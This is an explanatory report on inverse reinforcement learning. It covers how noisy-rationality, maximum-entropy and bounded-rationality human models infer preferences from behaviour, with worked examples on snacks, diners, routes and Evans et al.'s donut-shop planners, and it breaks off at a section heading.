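# Bounded rationality and individual differences in inverse reinforcement learning

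## How inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each state and action a number for how much the agent values it, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer, usually an algorithm, instead watches a demonstrator, usually a person, and tries to infer the reward function the demonstrator is pursuing. Economists have long used a similar approach, called revealed preference.

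Biologists apply inverse reinforcement learning to animal behaviour, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Owain Evans and a co-author mention a more ambitious use in a post on the Alignment Forum, learning human values to make AI systems safe, which they associate especially with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

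How much the demonstrator's quirks matter depends on what the inferred reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate a skill can accept a reward function that misdescribes the demonstrator, as long as it helps with the imitation. An observer who wants to know what a person actually prefers needs an accurate one.

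The problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In Russell's definition, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms, which assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Real demonstrators make mistakes, and within a decade the field had moved to probabilistic versions that allow for them, including those in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). When Ramachandran and Amir restate Russell's definition in the standard formalism, they keep the behaviour and the environment but leave out the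 sensory inputs, which in effect assumes that the demonstrator sees the world exactly as the observer does.

### The decision problem in symbols

That standard formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$ (the situations the demonstrator can be in), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there. The demonstrator's total reward over time is

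$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

so a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma$ near 1 the demonstrator is patient.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions one needs to know what each is worth once its consequences have played out, and the optimal Q-function records this:

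$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of acting perfectly from then on. A perfect agent always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

People are imperfect agents, so what they do depends on more than what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the mapping from preferences to behaviour the planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, $\pi=p(R)$. The planner includes all of the person's competence and biases. The observer sees the policy, or samples from it, and must invert $p$ to infer $R$, which requires some idea of what $p$ is. The planner that the observer assumes is called the human model, and it is misspecified if it differs from the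 demonstrator's true planner.

### Bayesian inference over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir treat each action as evidence. The observer begins with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions, watches the demonstrator take actions $a_1,a_2,\dots$ in states $s_1,s_2,\dots$, and applies Bayes' theorem to this data $D$:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R).$$

Multiplying the probabilities like this requires the demonstrator to follow one fixed policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, so someone who is still learning violates both assumptions.

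The human model enters through the factor $P(a\mid s,R)$. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The probability that the demonstrator chooses an action rises exponentially with its value, $Q^*$. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices become closer to optimal. At $\beta=1$, the demonstrator picks an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose $Q^*$ is a point lower. Serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones, which is a sensible first guess about people. However, $Q^*$ is still the value that a flawless planner with full knowledge of the environment would compute, so the formula allows for human error only in the final choice of action.

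Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an observer who must act on this distribution can minimise the expected loss by behaving optimally for its mean. They tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and another planned only $k$ steps ahead. In both cases the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is only mildly encouraging about shortsighted demonstrators, because $k$ was just below the length of the task and the demonstrator missed very little.

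Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so in a deterministic environment a path's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. They did this because a model that chooses step by step can favour one of several equally good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The action-based model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, giving the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas the path-based model gives each route a third. On about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path-based model's predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance in unseen trips, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-based model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward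 function to all 25 drivers, as a "collective utility function", and did not model differences between them.

A later refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles stochastic environments more cleanly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the time. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its policy random. The choice rule has the same exponential shape, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but a "soft" Q replaces $Q^*$. The soft Q uses a smoothed maximum over future actions, $\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}$, in place of the ordinary maximum, so the demonstrator expects its future choices to be random too. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections, because a missed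 connection would greatly reduce the reward. An optimal agent would take the faster route.

Economists arrived at the same soft formula from a different direction. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person makes no mistakes. Each option carries a small extra reward that the person can see and the observer cannot. Under a particular assumption about how these extra rewards vary, perfect choices look exactly like noisy ones to the observer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure irrationality.

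### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even with the planner known exactly, behaviour does not pin down a single reward function. Ng and Russell had already met this problem, which they called degeneracy: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" anything. Less trivially, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (Under noisy rationality, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives identical choice probabilities, so the observer can learn the scale of the rewards only by fixing $\beta$.) The other standard case is potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and set

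$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, a constant that depends on the starting state but not on the demonstrator's actions. The added terms therefore lower the Q-values of all actions in a given state by the same amount, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by rescaling, by potential shaping, and by shifting reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. These differences don't affect predictions of behaviour in the same environment, but they can in a new one. If a reward on states and actions includes the average shaping term, it also depends on the old environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that two such rewards, indistinguishable in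 the old environment, can imply different behaviour in the new one. Observing the demonstrator in several sufficiently different environments removes much of this ambiguity, provided the human model is right.

### A snack, a meal and an unknown horizon

Uncertainty about the human model changes even a very small inference problem. Suppose a person stands beside a snack worth 4 to them. Some distance away is a meal worth either 2 or 10 to them, and the observer considers the two values equally likely. There is no discounting, the walk takes no effort, and $\beta=1$. The person takes the snack.

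A noisily rational observer, meaning one who assumes noisy rationality, computes how likely that choice was under each value:

$$P(\text{snack}\mid 2)=\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2}\approx0.881,\qquad P(\text{snack}\mid 10)=\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^{10}}\approx0.0025.$$

The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that the meal is worth 10 is $0.0025/(0.0025+0.881)\approx0.003$. The observer is almost certain that the person places little value on the meal.

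Now suppose the observer knows that this person cannot see as far ahead as the meal, and that the person therefore counts the meal as 0 whatever it is worth. The probability of taking the snack is $e^4/(e^4+e^0)\approx0.982$ under both possible values of the meal. The posterior is $0.982/(0.982+0.982)=0.5$, the same as the prior, because the meal's value did not affect the choice.

An observer who thinks shortsightedness as likely as not averages the two models:

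$$P(\text{snack}\mid 10)=\tfrac12(0.0025)+\tfrac12(0.982)\approx0.492,$$
$$P(\text{snack}\mid 2)=\tfrac12(0.881)+\tfrac12(0.982)\approx0.931.$$

This gives $0.492/(0.492+0.931)\approx0.35$ for the value 10. The same calculation raises the probability that the person is shortsighted from 0.5 to 0.69.

Lowering $\beta$ can give a similarly cautious answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the noisily rational observer ends at 0.39, but it also learns less from every other choice the person makes, including the informative ones.

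Moving the meal closer helps observers infer its value. When it is on the next table, even a shortsighted planner sees it, so both kinds of person count it at full value. They take it with probability 0.998 if it is worth 10 and 0.119 if it is worth 2. Each observer's probability that the meal is worth 10 then changes as follows.

| Observer's human model | After the distant meal is passed up | If the person then takes the nearby meal | If the person takes the snack again |
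|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, sees the meal | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| Certainly shortsighted | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| Either, with equal odds | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.0015 |

The experiment separates the explanations well for the undecided observer. A switch to the meal raises the probability of shortsightedness to 0.91, while a second snack lowers it to 0.53 and leaves dislike of the meal as the obvious explanation. The noisily rational observer can explain the switch only as a fluke, and stays at 0.02. More data of the same kind make this worse, since each further round in which the distant meal is refused and the nearby meal is taken cuts the odds on 10 by a factor of about 43. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort inference under noisy rationality. How large the resulting errors get in realistic tasks is a separate question.

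The switch alone does not show that a person has a fixed horizon, because a steep discounter would switch as well. With $\gamma=0.8$, a meal worth 10 that is four steps away counts for about 4.1, and the discounter is about equally likely to choose the meal or the snack. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to move the meal closer in stages. The discounter's probability of choosing the meal rises gradually, while a person with a fixed horizon ignores it until it comes within the horizon and then almost always chooses it.

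### What else could be hidden

Planning depth is one latent individual factor, that is, an unobserved trait or circumstance of the demonstrator, other than the reward, that shapes behaviour. Someone who would love the meal might take the snack for any of these reasons:

- Planning depth: they work out consequences only so many steps ahead, and the meal lies beyond that.
- Attention: the meal is within reach of their planning, but they never noticed the sign for it.
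- Time preference: they see the meal and discount it heavily because it comes later. The discounting may also be inconsistent, so that a plan made in the morning collapses when the snack is in front of them.
- Beliefs: they think the restaurant is closed, or that the road there leads somewhere else. A person's own picture of what each action leads to is their internal dynamics model, and it can be wrong. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), for instance, simulated agents catch virtual fireflies knowing the structure of the task but not its exact parameters, and the observer tries to recover what they believe.
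- Information: they know something true that the observer does not, such as that the kitchen has run out of the good dish.
- Learning history: they have never tried the meal, or are still finding out what they like.

These factors vary from person to person, and an observer can mistake that variation for a difference in preferences. Suppose two diners both value the meal at 10, but only one is farsighted. The farsighted diner walks to the meal, and the other takes the snack. An observer who assumes that both are noisily rational assigns a probability of 0.89 to the farsighted diner valuing the meal at 10, but only 0.003 to the other diner doing so, and wrongly concludes that their tastes differ.

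The Bayesian remedy is to give the hidden factor a symbol, $z$, and infer it along with the reward:

$$P(R,z\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(z)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R,z).$$

The undecided observer in the snack example did this with a $z$ that took two values. Any observer has to decide which factors $z$ may contain, and how likely each is, before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of observed behaviour can determine these choices. Using the ordinary noisily rational model also involves such a choice, because it puts all the weight of $P(z)$ on a single value and uses that value for everyone.

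## The case for treating human error as noise

The standard noisily rational model uses one number, the rationality parameter $\beta$, to represent every way a person differs from a perfect planner. This is a crude description of people, but it is practical because it lets observers learn from millions of demonstrations. Treating error as random also requires very few assumptions, which is appropriate when an observer knows nothing about a person's particular limits and has little reason to assume one over another.

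### Assuming as little as possible

Maximum-entropy IRL turns that principle into an algorithm. The observer chooses measurable features of each step, such as minutes of driving or number of tolls, and models the reward as a weighted sum of them, $R(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s,a)$. The observer then looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. Many policies can match them, since a driver who averages one toll per trip might pay one every time or two on every other trip. The method picks the most random of these policies, because choosing a more regular one would mean assuming a habit that the averages do not establish.

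Solving this problem gives one multiplier per feature, and the multipliers turn out to be the reward weights $\theta$. The policy that comes with them is the exponential choice rule with the soft Q. Rawat and Rust show that maximising the likelihood of the observed actions leads to the same weights, and that the observer can find them by repeatedly nudging $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log L=\mu_D-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

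Here $\mu_D$ is the average discounted feature total in the demonstrations, and the second term is the expected total under the current policy. If drivers pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, the weight on tolls falls. Each round takes a backward pass to compute the soft Q-values, a forward pass to compute the expected features, and a small update to the weights. With a weighted-sum reward the problem is convex, so the observer cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

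Assuming random error also keeps the data usable. A model of flawless drivers gives probability zero to any trip with a wrong turn. The exponential rule gives every trip some probability, so the observer can learn from all of them. The original algorithm required a list of every state and every transition probability, but later versions in Rawat and Rust's survey replace hand-picked features with neural networks and exact computation with sampled behaviour. One family of these methods trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the model's, and needs no explicit transition probabilities.

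### A perfect chooser who looks random

The same choice rule follows from the economists' models, in which nobody makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust write the extra reward that only the person sees as $\varepsilon$, a part of the state with one number per action. It stands for whatever the observer missed: a headache, a passenger's request, rain on the cycle path. The person takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. With two options, the observer sees $a$ chosen with probability

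$$P(a)=P\big(\varepsilon(b)-\varepsilon(a)\le Q(a)-Q(b)\big).$$

Suppose each $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale $\sigma$, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. The difference between two such draws has a logistic distribution, and so

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(a)-Q(b))/\sigma}}=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}}{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}+e^{Q(b)/\sigma}}.$$

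This is the noisily rational rule with $\beta=1/\sigma$, and it extends to any number of options. Someone who will choose this way again tomorrow expects $\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$ from tomorrow's best option. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the same smoothed maximum, so the Q in the formula is the soft Q.

The economic reading also explains the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care how random their own policy is. In the economic model, the bonus is the average hidden reward of the options the person takes, which is $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for option $a$. If someone takes an option one time in a hundred, its hidden reward averages $4.6\sigma$ on those occasions, because people tend to take a rarely chosen option when its hidden reward is unusually high.

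Whether the randomness is error or hidden reward matters to anyone who wants to help, but the choice frequencies are the same in both cases. With $\beta=1$, a person takes a dish worth 2 points less than the alternative about 12 per cent of the time. A helper who prevents these choices gains the person 2 points each time if they are slips, but makes the person worse off if there were private reasons for them.

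The derivation assumes that the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution and are drawn anew at every step. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive, and say that computational convenience motivates the second. The model can account for a driver who takes the slow road because it is raining today, but not for one who takes it every day because a friend lives there. Rawat and Rust also concede that people cannot be perfect optimisers, since AlphaZero, a game-playing program, beats every human at chess and Go.

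### Routes in Google Maps

The best argument for treating human error as noise is that the approach has worked at scale. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's road network as a decision problem with about 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Their data were 110 million trips by people using navigation. Their largest reward model combines a separate reward for every link in the network, 360 million parameters in all, with a neural network that scores features such as travel time, distance and road surface.

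Barnes and colleagues count a recommended route as correct only if it matches the driven route exactly. A hand-tuned baseline, the fastest route with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8 per cent of driving routes worldwide. The IRL model matched 49.6 per cent, which is the 16 per cent relative improvement that Rawat and Rust cite. Their upper figure, 24 per cent, is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which Barnes and colleagues could test only in a smaller set of cities.

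Comparisons in nine cities show how much of this comes from the noise. The table gives the share of driving routes that each human model matched exactly when paired with its best-performing reward model.

| Human model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline, no IRL | 42.7% |
| Driver always takes the best route | 48.5% |
| Noise in each choice, as in Bayesian IRL | 49.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 50.1% |
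| Noise for a limited number of steps, then the best route | 50.3% |

Allowing for noise helps, but by less than two percentage points. The richness of the reward function matters more. Maximum-entropy IRL with a simple weighted-sum reward matched only 45.2 per cent.

In the winning method, the modelled driver chooses noisily for the first $H$ steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. The method becomes maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ is infinite and Bayesian IRL when $H$ is 1. It was most accurate with a horizon of 10 steps, where it also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it.

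That is a reasonable guess, but the result is weak evidence for it. The improvement over the next-best IRL method was 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers, and Barnes and colleagues counted differences as significant at $p<0.122$, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Also, the modelled driver still knows the whole map beyond the tenth step and plans over it perfectly, so it is not shortsighted in the way the diner who could not see the distant meal was.

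Barnes and colleagues also say that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. People drove through anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This improved the recommended routes, but reading the reward as a preference would wrongly imply that drivers valued the gate itself.

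### Why a wrong rationality parameter can be harmless

The noise view has another advantage when there is only one demonstrator: the observer does not need to know $\beta$. Take the equation for the optimal Q-function and multiply both sides by a positive constant $c$:

$$c\,Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c\,R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}c\,Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

So $cQ^*$ solves the equation for the reward $cR$. As that equation has only one solution, multiplying the reward by $c$ multiplies every Q-value by $c$. Now suppose the demonstrator's true parameter is $\beta$ and the observer assumes $\hat\beta$. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of the parameter and the Q-values, and

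$$\beta\,Q^*_{R}=\hat\beta\,Q^*_{\hat R}\qquad\text{when}\qquad \hat R=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}R.$$

The observer's model with reward $\hat R$ therefore fits the demonstrator exactly in every state. If the true $\beta$ is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred reward is half its true size. The inferred rewards still rank every policy correctly, so an assistant that optimises $\hat R$ does what the person would want. The same holds for the soft Q, because dividing its equation by $\alpha$ leaves only the ratio $R/\alpha$.

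The argument holds only if the scale of the reward is free. In the snack example, the observer had fixed the meal's possible values at 2 and 10 in advance, so changing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 changed the answer a lot. Scale also matters in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which scores policies with their randomness included. Its guarantees still hold when $\beta$ is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

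### Pooling people of different reliability

The harmlessness disappears once the observer combines several people. Suppose two diners have the same tastes. Both value soup at 1 point more than a sandwich, and curry at 3 points more. One diner is steady, with $\beta=2$, and the other is erratic, with $\beta=0.5$. Offered the sandwich and one alternative, they take the alternative with these probabilities:

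| Alternative to the sandwich | True advantage | Steady diner | Erratic diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0.881 | 0.622 |
| Curry | 3 | 0.998 | 0.818 |

The observer might see the steady diner choose only between sandwich and soup, and the erratic diner only between sandwich and curry. If the observer assumes $\beta=1$ for both, the log-odds of the choices give soup an advantage over the sandwich of $\ln(0.881/0.119)\approx2$, and curry an advantage of $\ln(0.818/0.182)\approx1.5$. The observer would conclude that people prefer soup to curry, although both diners prefer curry by 2 points. Another shared value of $\beta$ would rescale both numbers but leave the order wrong, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it either.

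Balanced data help only partly. If each diner faces both choices equally often, the pooled frequencies are 0.752 for soup and 0.908 for curry, which imply advantages of 1.11 and 2.28. The order is now right, but curry's inferred advantage is about twice soup's, when it should be three times as large. This error is enough to cause bad decisions. For example, a gamble that gives curry with probability 0.4 and otherwise a sandwich is worth 1.2 to both diners, so they would rather have it than soup. The observer orders the soup because it values the gamble at only 0.91, compared with 1.11 for soup.

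Giving each person their own $\beta$ solves the problem, as long as their choices overlap. The steady diner's log-odds for soup are four times the erratic diner's, so the observer can infer that the steady diner's $\beta$ is four times as large and correct the curry figure accordingly. This correction assumes that the two diners have the same tastes. By the rescaling argument, a steady diner who cared a quarter as much about every dish would choose exactly as the erratic diner does, so the observer cannot tell, however many of these choices they see, whether the erratic diner is less reliable or cares less.

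### Letting the noise vary

Researchers have built this repair into working systems. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let reliability differ by person and by situation, since one demonstrator may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Each state gets a list of the skills it calls for, each demonstrator gets a list of aptitudes, and the match between the two gives a skill level $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is then a blend of the best policy and random choice among the $|A|$ actions:

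$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

The method fits the skills and the best policy together, from demonstrations labelled only by who gave them. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7 per cent. It imitates behaviour and does not infer a reward. It also faces an ambiguity, because demonstrators who split 70/30 between two moves may be following a 70/30 best policy perfectly or a 90/10 best policy with skill 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can resolve this ambiguity when it is given the skills each state requires and the states share those skills closely enough. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a similar change to noisy rationality by replacing $\beta$ with a function of the state, $\beta(s)$.

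Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, apply this idea to rewards. Each demonstrator $i$ has a precision $\beta_i$ and a personal bias $\varepsilon_i$, so they act on the reward weights $\theta+\varepsilon_i$ instead of the true weights $\theta$. The estimate of $\theta$ gives more weight to more precise demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on pooled data, with equally many demonstrations from each person, yields a policy that performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

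Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested their method on simulated demonstrators in a grid world, where it did 30 per cent better on average than ordinary IRL. The gains were largest when the demonstrators were biased, especially when they were also precise. When the demonstrators were merely imprecise, ordinary IRL did well too. In these experiments, then, random error did less harm than consistent bias, as defenders of the noise view would hope. In a harder simulated task, landing a spacecraft, the method scored 1.28 times as much as the best of several imprecise and biased demonstrators, while the version without personal terms scored 0.68 times as much. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the inferred rewards only in the grid world, and they offer no guarantee that these are better than the rewards from ordinary IRL.

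### Errors that repeat

All these models still draw a new error at every step. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that this is the main flaw in noisy rationality, because people tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Their example is a person who has taken a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. An observer who knows the person wants a short walk, and models them as noisily rational, still predicts the shorter route on day five because the model treats each day's error as independent of the previous ones.

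Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to whole policies:

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect. The person in effect draws one policy, probably a good one, and sticks to it. Each action then tells the observer something about which policy it was. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing, though it had seen no human data beforehand and adapted within a three-minute game.

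This comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player did nothing, so a model with no knowledge of the reward also scored well by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the noisy rationality model improved, but the new model still did better.

They gave their models the reward, but repeated errors are much more serious for an observer who has to infer it. Suppose the walker values one route, short or long, 1 point more than the other, and the observer initially thinks either preference equally likely. With $\beta=1$ and independent errors, each day on the long route multiplies the odds that the walker prefers it by $e\approx2.7$. After four days the observer is 98 per cent sure, and after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if the walker chose the long route once, noisily, and has followed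 it out of habit ever since, the observer has only one independent observation, and the probability stays at 73 per cent however long the habit lasts.

An observer who assumes independent noise cannot discover this mistake from the fit of the model. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ perfectly fits any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability. Under the soft rule with $\sigma=1$, the value of every state is then $\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$, so future value doesn't affect the choice and the predicted choice probabilities are $\pi$ itself. Under this reward, the person appears to want whatever their habits, blind spots and misconceptions lead them to do.

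The extensions only partly avoid this problem. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that models of this type still assume a person plans all the way ahead, and put the deviations into the choice rule. A latent inference budget, by contrast, limits the planning itself. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid world, the demonstrators' biases drew them too often to one corner, and ordinary IRL inferred that the corner was valuable. The version with personal biases corrected this, but Beliaev and Pedarsani had drawn each simulated demonstrator's bias at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. Behaviour depends only on the sum $\theta+\varepsilon_i$, and the method keeps the personal terms small, so it assigns any shared bias to $\theta$. For example, if every driver in a city misses the same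 badly signed turning, the model will infer that they dislike the road it leads to.

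## Modelling time inconsistency and false beliefs

If every driver misses the same turning because of a bad sign, an observer who knows about the sign can include it in the human model, so that the missed turning no longer counts as evidence of what drivers like. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue for treating known human limits this way in general. In their example, a model can predict very well the behaviour of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and still be wrong about what that person values. They therefore build a planner with false beliefs and inconsistent discounting, and infer both together with the preferences.

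### Discounting that reverses a plan

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its face value, where $k$ sets how steep the discounting is. With $k=1$ and delay measured in days, 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts for only 55. Delaying both offers by 30 days reverses the preference, because $100/31\approx3.23$ is less than $110/32\approx3.44$. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but abandons the plan when day 30 arrives. An exponential discounter never reverses preference in this way, because a 30-day delay multiplies the value of both offers by the same factor, $\gamma^{30}$.

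Discounting alone does not settle how such a person plans, because the plan depends on what they expect their later self to do. Evans and colleagues give the planner an imagined delay $d$. In this report's symbols, the value of action $a$ in state $s$, imagined at delay $d$, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

and the planner chooses $a$ with probability $C(a;s,d)\propto e^{\beta\,EU_{s,d}[a]}$. When the person actually acts, $d$ is 0. The remaining question is where the imagined next action $a'$ comes from:

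- A naive planner draws it from $C(s',d+1)$, and so assumes that their future self will weigh rewards exactly as they do today.
- A sophisticated planner draws it from $C(s',0)$, the rule their future self will really follow, but still judges the result from today's standpoint.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues place these planners in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, passes the farther donut branch on the way, and goes in. Beth walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the donuts.

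An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a donut is worth 4 on arrival, and a meal at the café is worth 10 one step after arrival. (Evans and colleagues also split rewards into immediate and delayed parts, to model tempting food.) Walking carries no penalty, $k=1$, and there is no noise.

| Option | Delay from the start | Value at the start | Value at the farther branch's door |
|---|---|---|---|
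| Nearer donut branch | 4 | 0.80 | – |
| Farther donut branch | 5 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| Café by the long route | 10 | 0.91 | – |

Alice is naive. She chooses the option with the highest value, 1.25, and expects to walk past the donuts, but at the door a donut is worth 4 to her and walking on is worth only 3.33. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 0.67 to her now, so she compares the long route with the nearer branch and picks the long route.

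An observer can use the same reasoning to infer preferences from behaviour. Alice's path makes little sense for an exponential discounter, who would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a donut and kept walking if she wanted the café. If Alice is naive and a donut is worth 4, the café must be worth more than 6.4 for her to set out towards it and less than 12 for her to give in. Beth's detour implies that the café is worth between 8.8 and 12 to her, because above 12 she could trust herself on the short route.

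The paths also constrain $k$. If the donut is worth $x$ and the café $v$, Alice's behaviour requires $v/(1+7k)>x/(1+4k)$ at the start and $x>v/(1+2k)$ at the door, and both can hold only if $k>1/8$. The same steps for Beth give $k>1/2$. In their full inference, Evans and colleagues similarly find that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café above the donuts, but not by too much.

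### Adding false beliefs

Beth's long route also passes the noodle shop. Suppose the shop was shut and she may not have known. Then perhaps she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café.

To allow for this, Evans and colleagues give the planner a probability distribution $p(s)$ over possible states of the world. After each observation $o$, the planner updates this distribution by Bayes' theorem, $p(s\mid o)\propto p(s)\,p(o\mid s)$. For example, Beth may be 90 per cent sure that the shop is open before she sees that its windows are dark. If she expects dark windows at 10 per cent of open shops and at all shut ones, her confidence drops to $0.09/(0.09+0.10)\approx0.47$. The planner averages the value of each action over its beliefs, including those it expects to hold later. These beliefs concern facts such as which shops are open, so wrong beliefs about what an action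 does need a different model.

The observer then infers the reward together with the hidden factors, as in the snack example. These factors are the person's initial beliefs, the discount strength $k$, the rationality parameter $\beta$ and the type of discounting (none, naive or sophisticated). Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors over bounded ranges, but the unknowns become dependent once the observer sees the data. For example, Beth's route suggests that she loves noodles if she strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew the shop was shut.

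### Two donuts and one salad

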